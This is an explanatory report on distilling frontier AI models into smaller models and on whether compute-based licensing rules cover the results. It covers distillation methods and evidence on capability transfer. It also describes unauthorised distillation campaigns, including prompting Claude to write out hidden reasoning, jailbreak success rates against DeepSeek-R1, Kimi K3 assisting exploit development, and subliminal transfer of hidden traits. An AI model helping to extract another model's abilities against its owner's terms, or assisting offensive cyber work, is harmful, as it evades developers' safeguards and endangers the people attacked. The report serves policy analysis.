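# Distillation of licensed frontier AI models into unlicensed smaller models

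## What is distillation, and what would a frontier licence cover?

Distillation is a method of training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run, and the aim is to give it part of the teacher's ability without repeating the work that produced the teacher. Developers have done this for more than a decade, mostly with their own models.

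Distillation matters to regulation because several governments now attach legal duties to AI models according to how much computation was used to train them. Some proposals go further and would require a licence for the largest training runs. A student model can be trained with far less computation than its teacher, so licensing large runs may not control the abilities those runs produce.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

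A neural network that sorts images or writes text computes a score, called a logit, for every possible answer, then turns the scores into probabilities. The possible answers are categories for an image classifier and tokens (words or word fragments) for a language model, which repeats the calculation for each token it writes.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained small networks to reproduce these probabilities instead of only the right answers. Their reason was that the wrong answers carry information too. A network looking at a picture of a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a much tinier one to "carrot", and the ratio between the two reflects how the network groups things. Such probabilities sit so close to zero that they barely affect training, so the three researchers softened them with a "temperature" $T$:

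$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for answer $i$ and $q_i$ is its probability. At $T = 1$, logits of 10, 5 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. At $T = 5$, the same logits give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the student can also learn from the probabilities of the second and third answers. The developer runs both models on the same inputs at the same high temperature, adjusts the student until its probabilities approach the teacher's, and then sets the student's temperature back to 1 for use.

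On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. The gap probably overstates the benefit, since the 146-error network had none of the usual safeguards against memorising its training data. In a second experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the small network's training set. After one correction to its built-in bias against that digit, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned most of what it needed to know about 3s from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

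This form of distillation requires the teacher's probabilities, and some variants also use its internal activations. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls it "white-box" for that reason. Developers have this access to their own models, and anyone has it to an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download and run. Customers send queries to the leading commercial models through an API, a software interface to a hosted model, and receive text in reply. Most of these models do not expose logits, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

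### Learning from text

The simplest method in current use needs only the teacher's text. The developer writes or collects a large set of prompts, sends them to the teacher, stores the answers, perhaps discards the bad ones, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. At each position in a stored answer, the student assigns probabilities to the next token, and training raises the probability of the token the teacher wrote. Each example carries less information than in the older method, because the student is trained on one token at each position instead of the teacher's whole distribution.

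Developers recover some of the loss by collecting reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. A trace for a mathematics problem may run to thousands of tokens, and it shows the student how to reach the answer as well as the answer itself. If the teacher's provider hides the trace, a distiller can ask for a substitute. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillers asking its model Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a completed response.

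### Using the teacher as a grader

The newest of the main methods is a form of reinforcement learning. The student makes several attempts at a task, the teacher scores each one, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. One advantage is that the student gets feedback on its own mistakes, whereas fine-tuning only shows it the teacher's finished work.

*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of on-policy distillation that needs only text from the teacher. For each problem, the teacher writes four answers and the student writes eight. The teacher then compares the two sets and writes four to twelve weighted marking criteria that target what the student's answers lack. It checks each student answer against every criterion, without being told which model wrote it, and the answer's reward is the weighted share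 of criteria it passes. The method uses the teacher heavily, because each problem requires 32 to 96 yes-or-no verdicts.

The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the student was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The student's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 24% to 65%. Two simpler schemes, which reduced the teacher's judgement to a single score, reached about 62%, so most of the gain came from having a strong grader and the elaborate criteria added a little. Because mathematics problems have checkable answers, a developer could also have trained the student by reinforcement learning without a teacher. The 41-point rise is therefore not a clean measure of the ability transferred from the teacher.

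The same researchers ran a matched comparison with an open-weight teacher, whose logits they could also use. The untrained student averaged 15.6% across four mathematics tests, and the teacher averaged 56.5%.

| Training method | What the teacher supplies | Student's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on stored answers | text | 17.3% |
| Matching probabilities on the student's own attempts | logits | 32.8% |
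| Marking the student's attempts against criteria | text | 45.9% |

Hong and colleagues attribute the text-only method's lead to the quality of its signal. Their criteria ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one 90% of the time. Ranking attempts by the probability the teacher assigned them did so only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance, apparently because the teacher gives fluent writing a higher probability than sound argument. The study tested one small student on one subject, so the poor result for fine-tuning may not generalise. But it is decent evidence that hiding a model's probabilities gives a provider limited protection. Fine-tuning on answers, fine-tuning on reasoning traces and grading all work through an ordinary API account.

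### Whose permission

None of these procedures is improper in itself. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in which kinds of distillation are considered legitimate, calls distillation a widely used and legitimate training method, and says leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A developer may also distil somebody else's model with the owner's consent. Distillation is unauthorised when the teacher's owner has forbidden it. Companies call this a "distillation attack" or "model extraction", though the distiller copies no parameters and the queries can look like any other user's. The training step is the same whether distillation is permitted or forbidden, so nobody can tell which it is from the technique alone.

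Talk of permission runs into an awkward word, because people use "licence" for three separate things:

- A *regulatory licence* is permission from a public authority to train or release a model.
- *Terms of use* are the contract under which a company lets customers query its model. Lawyers often describe what the customer gets as a licence to use the service.
- A *model licence* is the private document under which a company publishes a model's parameters for others to download.

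Only a government grants the first kind of licence. A company grants the second and third, and can forbid distillation in either. The three are independent. A developer could hold a regulatory licence for its model without banning distillation in its terms, or could break a rival's terms of use while complying with every public law on AI.

### A licence to train

In outline, a regulatory licence for training frontier models (the most capable models of the day) would require a developer to apply to an authority before starting a sufficiently large training run. The authority could refuse, or could attach conditions such as security for the model's parameters, tests for dangerous abilities, and safeguards to be in place before release. Training without the licence, or in breach of its conditions, would be an offence. International licensing is still only a proposal, since no treaty creates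 such a system and no international body has the power to issue a licence.

Proposals have to define which training runs count as large, and they generally do so in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, an elementary piece of arithmetic, and the biggest training runs use more than $10^{26}$ of them. The underlying worry is what a model can do, but an authority that wants to decide before training has no model to test. It does have the developer's plan for how many chips will run for how long. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* makes the usual case for computation, that it is measurable, knowable before training and tied to expensive hardware.

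California's legislature reasoned similarly. Its 2025 act on frontier models, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), tells state officials proposing new definitions to weigh whether developers can know before training that the law will cover them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training computation does well on all of these criteria. It is a weaker measure of danger, which the legislature acknowledged in a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Tech Policy Press calls computation a screen and not a definition of risk, partly because further training after the main run can change what a model does while using too little computation to take it over the threshold. Distillation is often this kind of training.

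### What comes nearest today

Current laws impose duties on developers but do not require them to get permission. In the European Union, a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP is presumed to carry "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. It can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. California's duties start above $10^{26}$ operations and consist mainly of publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the act, a developer with over $500 million in annual revenue may not develop or operate a frontier model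 in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement is a little like a permit but closer to registration, because the statement covers ownership and contacts, not whether the model is safe.

The US federal government came closer to licensing in 2026, though less formally. In an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House directed agencies to design a voluntary framework giving the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before developers release them to other trusted partners. A classified test of a model's cyber abilities, rather than any measure of computation, would determine whether the framework covers it. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, and a commentary in Just Security argued that it could not lawfully have created a licence without statutory authority.

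Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and it launched the model broadly only after the administration gave what Axios reported as a green light in July. Adam Conner describes this sequence in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar view by late June. "De facto licensing" seems a fair label for what happened to those two companies. It is harder to judge how far the label describes a settled system, because the government had still not published the framework when Conner returned to it in October in *The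 Many Open Questions* (2026).

### A student below the line

Suppose a licence is compulsory above $10^{26}$ FLOP. Company A gets one, trains a model with $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, passes the required tests, adds the required safeguards and sells access through an API. Company B has a model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. That training took about $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. B buys 800,000 answers from A's model, averaging 5,000 tokens each, and fine-tunes its own model on them once. The fine-tuning adds about $7 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, less than a thousandth of B's earlier total, so B remains at roughly a thirty-seventh of the threshold unless the law also counts A's computation.

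B does not need to apply for a licence. If A's terms forbade the purchase, A may be able to sue B for breach of contract, but the regulator would have no claim. Existing law would treat B similarly. California's and New York's frontier duties would not apply. In the EU, B would have the documentation and copyright duties that apply to any general-purpose model, but not the systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designated its model. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration left open models out of the American framework, so the framework would not cover B's model if B published the parameters. New York's original act counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, regardless of the student's own computation. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendment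 signed in March 2026 removed that provision.

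## How much of a large model's ability, and of its safeguards, passes to the student?

Company B's purchase in the example above would matter to a regulator only if 800,000 answers made B's model substantially more capable. Results since January 2025 suggest that they would, mainly in mathematics, programming and other work where the teacher's written steps show how to reach an answer. The first careful experiments on chatbots had suggested otherwise.

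### Students that copied the style

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers and claimed that the models nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They gathered ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, including about 50,000 from the sharing site ShareGPT, and fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this text. About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70% of the students' answers as equal or better.

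On standard tests of factual questions, coding and general knowledge, however, the students did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. More imitation data did not help. In one answer that Gudibande and colleagues print, a student explains a machine-learning technique using ChatGPT's layout, from the opening overview to the closing summary, but gets the content completely wrong. A crowd worker without the relevant expertise could easily miss the errors.

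Imitation worked much better on a narrow target. The researchers had ChatGPT write about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of one factual test, and a student trained on them came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. They argued that matching ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous and far more varied dataset, because theirs was perhaps a thousandth the size of the data used in pretraining (the main training run, on web-scale text). Starting from a larger base model improved the students more than adding imitation data did.

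### What reasoning traces changed

ChatGPT's answers in 2023 gave a student model conclusions with little of the working behind them. The reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, write traces in which they check results, abandon failed approaches and try again. Copying the form of an encyclopedia answer teaches a student to sound informed, but copying the form of a long solution, including the checks, may help it solve more problems.

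The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an early large-scale demonstration, with its own model as the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning six smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 samples generated with R1, the company's reasoning model, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Separately, DeepSeek trained one of the same base models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems.

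| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The distilled model scored higher than the other Qwen model on every test, closing between about two-fifths and four-fifths of the gap between that model and R1, depending on the test.

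This comparison is fairer than most because both students began from the same base model. But it covers only one company's reinforcement-learning recipe at one model size, and it leaves out the cost of making R1, which matters most to anyone hoping to do without a teacher. DeepSeek got R1's ability largely from reinforcement learning on a much bigger base model. An early version, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME during this stage of training, in which it saw no example traces. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is cheap and effective, but that pushing past the frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

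In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) got a large effect from far less data. They collected 59,029 questions, had a Gemini model write a reasoning trace for each, and selected 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and variety. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 8 of 30 problems to 15. With no further training, it solved 17 when the researchers stopped it from finishing and appended the word "Wait" so that it would recheck its work. The Gemini teacher solved 18.

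A thousand examples cannot have taught the model much mathematics. Only 53.6% of the traces reached a correct answer, and training on all 59,000 added little. The choice of examples mattered far more, since picking 1,000 at random, or simply taking the longest, lowered the AIME score by around 30 points. Most likely, Qwen already had the relevant knowledge from its own training, and the traces taught it to work longer and check itself. If so, *s1* is better evidence of how easily a distiller can bring out ability that a base model already has than of how much ability a teacher can add.

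### Results from 2026

Experiments with current commercial teachers have given less uniform results. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%, while training on questions and bare answers raised it only to 3.43%. This gain probably overstates how much ability the student gained from the traces, because a model that scores below 1% on school arithmetic is more likely to be failing to set out its answer in the expected form than failing at the arithmetic. On MATH, a harder set, the student reached 12% to 16% with traces and 11% with bare answers, so the traces added about five points at most. Summaries of the traces helped the student less than the full versions but still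 helped, which suggests that showing customers only summaries would reduce transfer without ending it.

In *Artifact Distillation*, Ozdayi and Wadhwa (2026) improved smaller models without training them, so the models' parameters did not change. The teacher, Claude Opus 4.5, solved sample problems and wrote its procedures into a bank of notes, which the smaller models consulted as they worked. Across four tasks, the notes raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 0.730 to 0.800, a modest gain. On spatial reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 with the notes scored 0.707, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 without them scored 0.647, and Haiku did so at 60% of the cost. Most definitions of distillation require training on another model's outputs, so a rule that used such a definition would not cover this method.

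Distillation also fails fairly often, though researchers introducing a new method have little reason to dwell on failures. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed distilled models for a different purpose. They trained 24, one for each combination of four small base models, three teachers and two sets of prompts. Five of the 24 did not improve on their base models.

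### What the student has to bring

DeepSeek trained six students on the same 800,000 samples, so their scores show how much depends on the student. On AIME, the Qwen students scored 28.9% at 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% at 7 billion, 69.7% at 14 billion and 72.6% at 32 billion. The choice of base model also mattered. A Llama student with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0%, about the same as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student, presumably because Qwen's own training had included more or better mathematics.

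*Beyond Imitation* (2026) suggests that small students are less able to complete a line of reasoning. It gave students part of a solution and measured how often they could finish it. A student with 0.6 billion parameters succeeded 71% of the time, and one with 4 billion succeeded 92%. Most of the difference came from the solutions that the smallest student found hard, where the rate rose from 48% to 85%. The larger students also had less to gain from distillation, since they could already complete most of the solutions.

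A better teacher does not always produce a better student. Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained many combinations of teacher and student and fitted an equation to the results. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) summarises its form, which is roughly

$$L_S \approx f(N_S, D_S, L_T)$$

Here $L_S$ is the student's cross-entropy, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text. $N_S$ is the student's number of parameters, $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on during distillation, and $L_T$ is the teacher's cross-entropy. Within the family of models studied, the teacher's size and training data affect $L_S$ only through $L_T$. If $N_S$ and $D_S$ are fixed, improving the teacher at first improves the student. Past some point, a better teacher makes the student worse, because the student can no longer match the teacher's predictions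 closely enough to benefit from them. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Training the student for longer changes which teacher is best for it.

Busbridge and colleagues studied students that learn from a teacher's probabilities during pretraining. A distiller with an API account has only text, usually of a different kind, so their equation applies loosely at best. Even so, developers' experience seems consistent with it. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the leading open projects have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often teaches best. A licensing authority therefore could not assume that distillers will always target the most capable licensed model.

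Facts transfer less readily than methods. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AIME, scoring 28.9% against 9.3% and 16.0%. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would give 25%, it scored 33.8%, while GPT-4o scored 49.9% and Claude 65.0%. A student can apply a way of checking algebra to problems it has never seen, but it learns an isolated fact only if an answer in its training set contains it. This is also the simplest explanation of the 2023 results, in which factual accuracy improved only on the kind of question the training data covered.

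Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to turn such results into a single estimate of how much training computation distillation can save. The saving depends heavily on the test. On GPQA, DeepSeek's students matched models that had used several times more pretraining computation, and on MATH the saving was several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's notes describe these students as learning from R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes fine-tuning on written samples, which makes the result more relevant to API customers. Epoch AI guesses that, averaged over a broad range of abilities, distillation reduces the computation needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same breadth of ability. The organisation calls its evidence patchy, and one of its main data points, Olmo 3, used distillation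 alongside other improvements.

### Whether a student can surpass its teacher

In the experiments above where a teacher's score is available, the student scored lower, but this need not always happen, for two reasons. First, distillers usually keep only the traces that end in a correct answer, so the student sees few of the teacher's mistakes. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes this filtering as part of the standard procedure. Second, a developer can follow distillation with reinforcement learning, and the teacher's ability then no longer limits the student's. DeepSeek's researchers deliberately left out that stage, though they expected it would have improved their students substantially.

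Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert attributes much of this to good internal distillation from Opus.

The White House took the opposite view in an April 2026 memorandum, which said that models from unauthorised distillation campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original". In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) replied that this had been true until a few months earlier but no longer held consistently, citing the cybersecurity abilities of GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Even if Lebovic is right, strength in one area does not show that GLM 5.1 is better than its alleged teachers overall, but it does suggest that regulators should not treat a teacher's test results as an upper limit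 on what models distilled from it can do.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

In a joint advisory of September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI wrote that distillation campaigns by Chinese AI companies "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy", according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. In November the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China found in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, made a weaker claim, quoted by Just Security, that distillation is "part of the reason" for the speed of Chinese progress.

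The amount of progress to explain depends on the measure. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months (ranging from four to 14). Epoch AI also estimates that the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

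In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot selected, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The headline Axios ran the day after the announcement, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), overstates K3's performance.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank critical of the Chinese companies, warns in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, "Convergence does not establish causation." Its own figures, read approximately off Epoch AI's chart, support this warning. The gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. The advisory traces the distillation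 campaigns back to at least late 2024. If they began around then, they overlap with only the last few months of the narrowing and with all of the widening. Earlier, unrecorded distillation could still have contributed to the narrowing, as could other factors, including the smuggled Nvidia chips that Axios mentions and the engineering gains that SCSP acknowledges.

Independent analysts mostly think distillation helps but isn't decisive. Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she said that public information leaves distillation's importance unclear, and that it is unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor. She reasoned that distillation supplies training data, but a developer still needs algorithms, chips and its own training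 process.

Lambert argues that distilled text is most useful in early fine-tuning, when a model first learns to reason or to handle a new subject. The largest gains now come later, from reinforcement learning, in which the model must generate its own attempts. Generating them takes most of the computing, and another company's model cannot supply them. As developers spend more on this stage, distillation contributes less to the final result. Lambert still estimates that Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude in their alleged campaigns, compared with the 20 billion his own team used to fine-tune Olmo 3. He thinks that this much could meaningfully improve a model, but considers DeepSeek's much smaller alleged collection negligible. The *s1* result is a reason to be wary of judging by volume, though a developer whose model already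 reasons well would presumably gain less from a few thousand traces than Muennighoff and colleagues did.

The analyst Ben Thompson disagrees about the later stage, and argues that distillation now happens during reinforcement learning and is becoming more important. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using Claude to grade answers. Lambert replies that graders are unreliable and that nobody could afford to use a model like Fable this way at scale. The experiment by Hong and colleagues partly supports both, because grading by a commercial model worked very well on a small student but used the teacher heavily. Public evidence does not show whether any Chinese company has done this at full scale.

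*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, goes further than Lambert and argues that cutting off access to American models would barely slow Chinese developers. It argues that they distill because it is cheaper and easier, but could instead pay human experts to write solutions, as American companies do, or start reinforcement learning without such solutions, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. R1-Zero is an imperfect example because its base model learned from web text, which might already have contained output from other companies' models. DeepSeek addressed this by repeating the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Alibaba had released before o1 existed. After the training, the model scored 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for its ordinary version. Reinforcement learning therefore works without a contaminated base model, though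 the test gives little evidence of how much it would improve a large one.

Everyone in this dispute has either an interest in the answer or limited evidence. Zyphra openly distils from other companies' models. Lambert builds open models, and Epoch AI relies on him for its estimate of how much data MiniMax collected and for its point about reinforcement learning, so the two are less independent than they look. The agencies may have intelligence that nobody else has seen, but what CyberScoop describes of their advisory is mostly evidence that companies collected outputs, not that the outputs affected their models. For example, the agencies allege that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi models including K3, while Lambert thinks that, given the timing, it likely had no impact on K3. Both could be right if Moonshot gathered the data too late to use much of it.

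K3 also fits poorly with the view that distillation is the core. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, by far the most of any open-weight model at its release, and nobody has alleged purchases of answers on a scale that could pretrain a model of that size. Training the same Chinese model with and without American outputs would settle the matter, but nobody outside the companies can run that experiment. Judging by the public evidence, distillation probably saved Chinese developers a good deal of time and computation in particular subjects, such as coding agents, but that evidence does not support calling it the "core".

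### Whether safeguards come along

A commercial model usually has two layers of protection. Its developer trains it to refuse certain requests, and the effects of that training are stored in its parameters. The provider also runs separate systems around the model, such as filters on questions and answers and monitoring of accounts. Distillation doesn't copy these systems, because they are separate software on the provider's servers. A student could learn to refuse if its training data included refusals. But a distiller who asks for solutions to mathematics and coding problems receives few refusals and has good reason to discard them.

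Much of a model's safety can depend on controls outside the model itself. DeepSeek tested R1 with and without its external risk-control system. Without the system, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the test questions when they were asked plainly and 85.9% when they were wrapped in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. With the system, the figures were 8.5% and 4.3%. Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model without the system. This loss of protection comes from publishing the parameters, not from distillation. DeepSeek's researchers advise people who build services on open models to add comparable controls.

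<br>

Government tests have repeatedly found weak safeguards in Chinese models. CAISI reported security shortcomings and censorship in DeepSeek's models. In 2026 it tested Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute. K3 helped with exploit development and offensive cyber operations without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In one of 10 attempts, it also completed a 32-step attack on a deliberately vulnerable simulated network after the testers had given it initial access, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Government testers rated Zhipu's newest model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet, and the House committees say that anyone can strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

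Distillation may not explain all of these results. The White House's April memorandum claims that distillation can strip away a model's guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), but a distilled model could be unprotected for any of three reasons: the teacher's safeguards did not pass to it, its developer never added adequate ones, or somebody removed them after release. The Zhipu finding concerns the third. None of the tests compares a distilled model with the same model trained without distillation, so none can distinguish between the first two.

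A student would not, however, pick up Chinese political censorship from ordinary Claude or GPT answers. DeepSeek had to add it, and Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek even used Claude to write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive queries. DeepSeek also trained R1 with a safety dataset of 106,000 prompts. A company that can shape its model's behaviour on politics can do the same for hacking, so weak safeguards in its models look more like a matter of priorities, skill or money than an unavoidable result of distillation. But distillation lets a developer acquire the ability without doing the safety work that the teacher's developer did, or that a licence would have required.

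The teacher's safeguards may still limit which abilities pass to the student. K3 did much worse than leading American models on the hardest exploit tests, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. One plausible mechanism is that American models often refuse requests for working exploits, which leaves a distiller little to copy. Zhipu's model is evidence that this protection does not last. The House committees cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's model could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu is very unlikely to have distilled that ability at scale from a model the public could not query, though it may have learned from later models that were on sale.

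### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student may also pick up traits that nobody can see in the data. Cloud and colleagues named this "subliminal learning" in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment. They instructed a teacher to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The output never mentioned cats, but a student fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes acquired the obsession and answered a question about its favourite animal with lines like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and another group found it in Google's Gemma.

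If harmful traits can pass to a student this way, a developer cannot make distilled data safe just by reading it and deleting the bad parts. Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily check whether that explanation applies to the GPT results.

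Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when teacher and student came from different base models. This limit matters more for unauthorised distillation, because one company's model normally has a different base from another's. The risk is greater when a company distils its own models, or when somebody fine-tunes an open-weight model on the outputs of a closely related model. A Qwen model trained on Claude's answers will probably pick up mainly what is visible in the text. That can include the way Claude introduces itself. Lambert thinks Chinese models sometimes introduce themselves as Claude because the phrase appears in the traces they were trained on.

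## Do compute thresholds catch a distilled model?

As in the example of Company B, distillation adds so little computation that it almost never pushes a model over a legal threshold. Current rules mostly cover a distilled model only if its developer had used enough computation before distillation began. The partial exceptions are the European Commission's power to designate capable models and New York's short-lived distillation clause.

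### What distillation adds to the count

The European Commission's guidance for developers, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives the rule of thumb applied earlier to Company B as a formula:

$$C \approx 6PD$$

Here $C$ is the number of FLOP, $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. To predict a token, a model performs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A teacher that only writes text skips the adjustment, so it uses about $2PD$ FLOP.

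The strongest of DeepSeek's Qwen students is a convenient example. Alibaba pretrained the base model, which has 32.5 billion parameters, on 18 trillion tokens. DeepSeek then fine-tuned it on about 800,000 samples from R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token. If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens and the student went through them once, it was fine-tuned on about 4 billion tokens.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP | Share of pretraining |
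|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba pretrains the student | 6 × 32.5 billion × 18 trillion | $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ | 100% |
| R1 writes the samples | 2 × 37 billion × 4 billion | $3.0 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.008% |
| The student trains on them | 6 × 32.5 billion × 4 billion | $7.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.022% |
| Distillation in total | | $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.03% |

Changing the assumptions makes little difference. If R1 had generated ten times as many samples and DeepSeek had thrown away nine in ten, distillation would have added about 0.1%. If the teacher had used a trillion parameters per token, the original 800,000 samples would have added 0.25%.

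DeepSeek would have needed about 24 trillion tokens of R1's output to bring this student up to the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP by the same method. That is more than Alibaba used for the pretraining, and 60 times Lambert's highest estimate of what Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected from Claude. Reaching the US threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP would have taken about 360 trillion tokens.

Distilling during pretraining takes much more compute, because the teacher must process every token the student sees. For 18 trillion tokens and a teacher with a trillion active parameters, running the teacher takes $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, ten times as much as the student's own training. If a law counted this compute, the student would be well over the European threshold. But this kind of distillation normally needs the teacher's output probabilities, which API customers rarely get.

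### Whether the accused models crossed a threshold

DeepSeek and Moonshot, both accused of unauthorised distillation, have published enough about some of their models to allow the same estimate. These are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, so $P$ here is the number of parameters active for each token.

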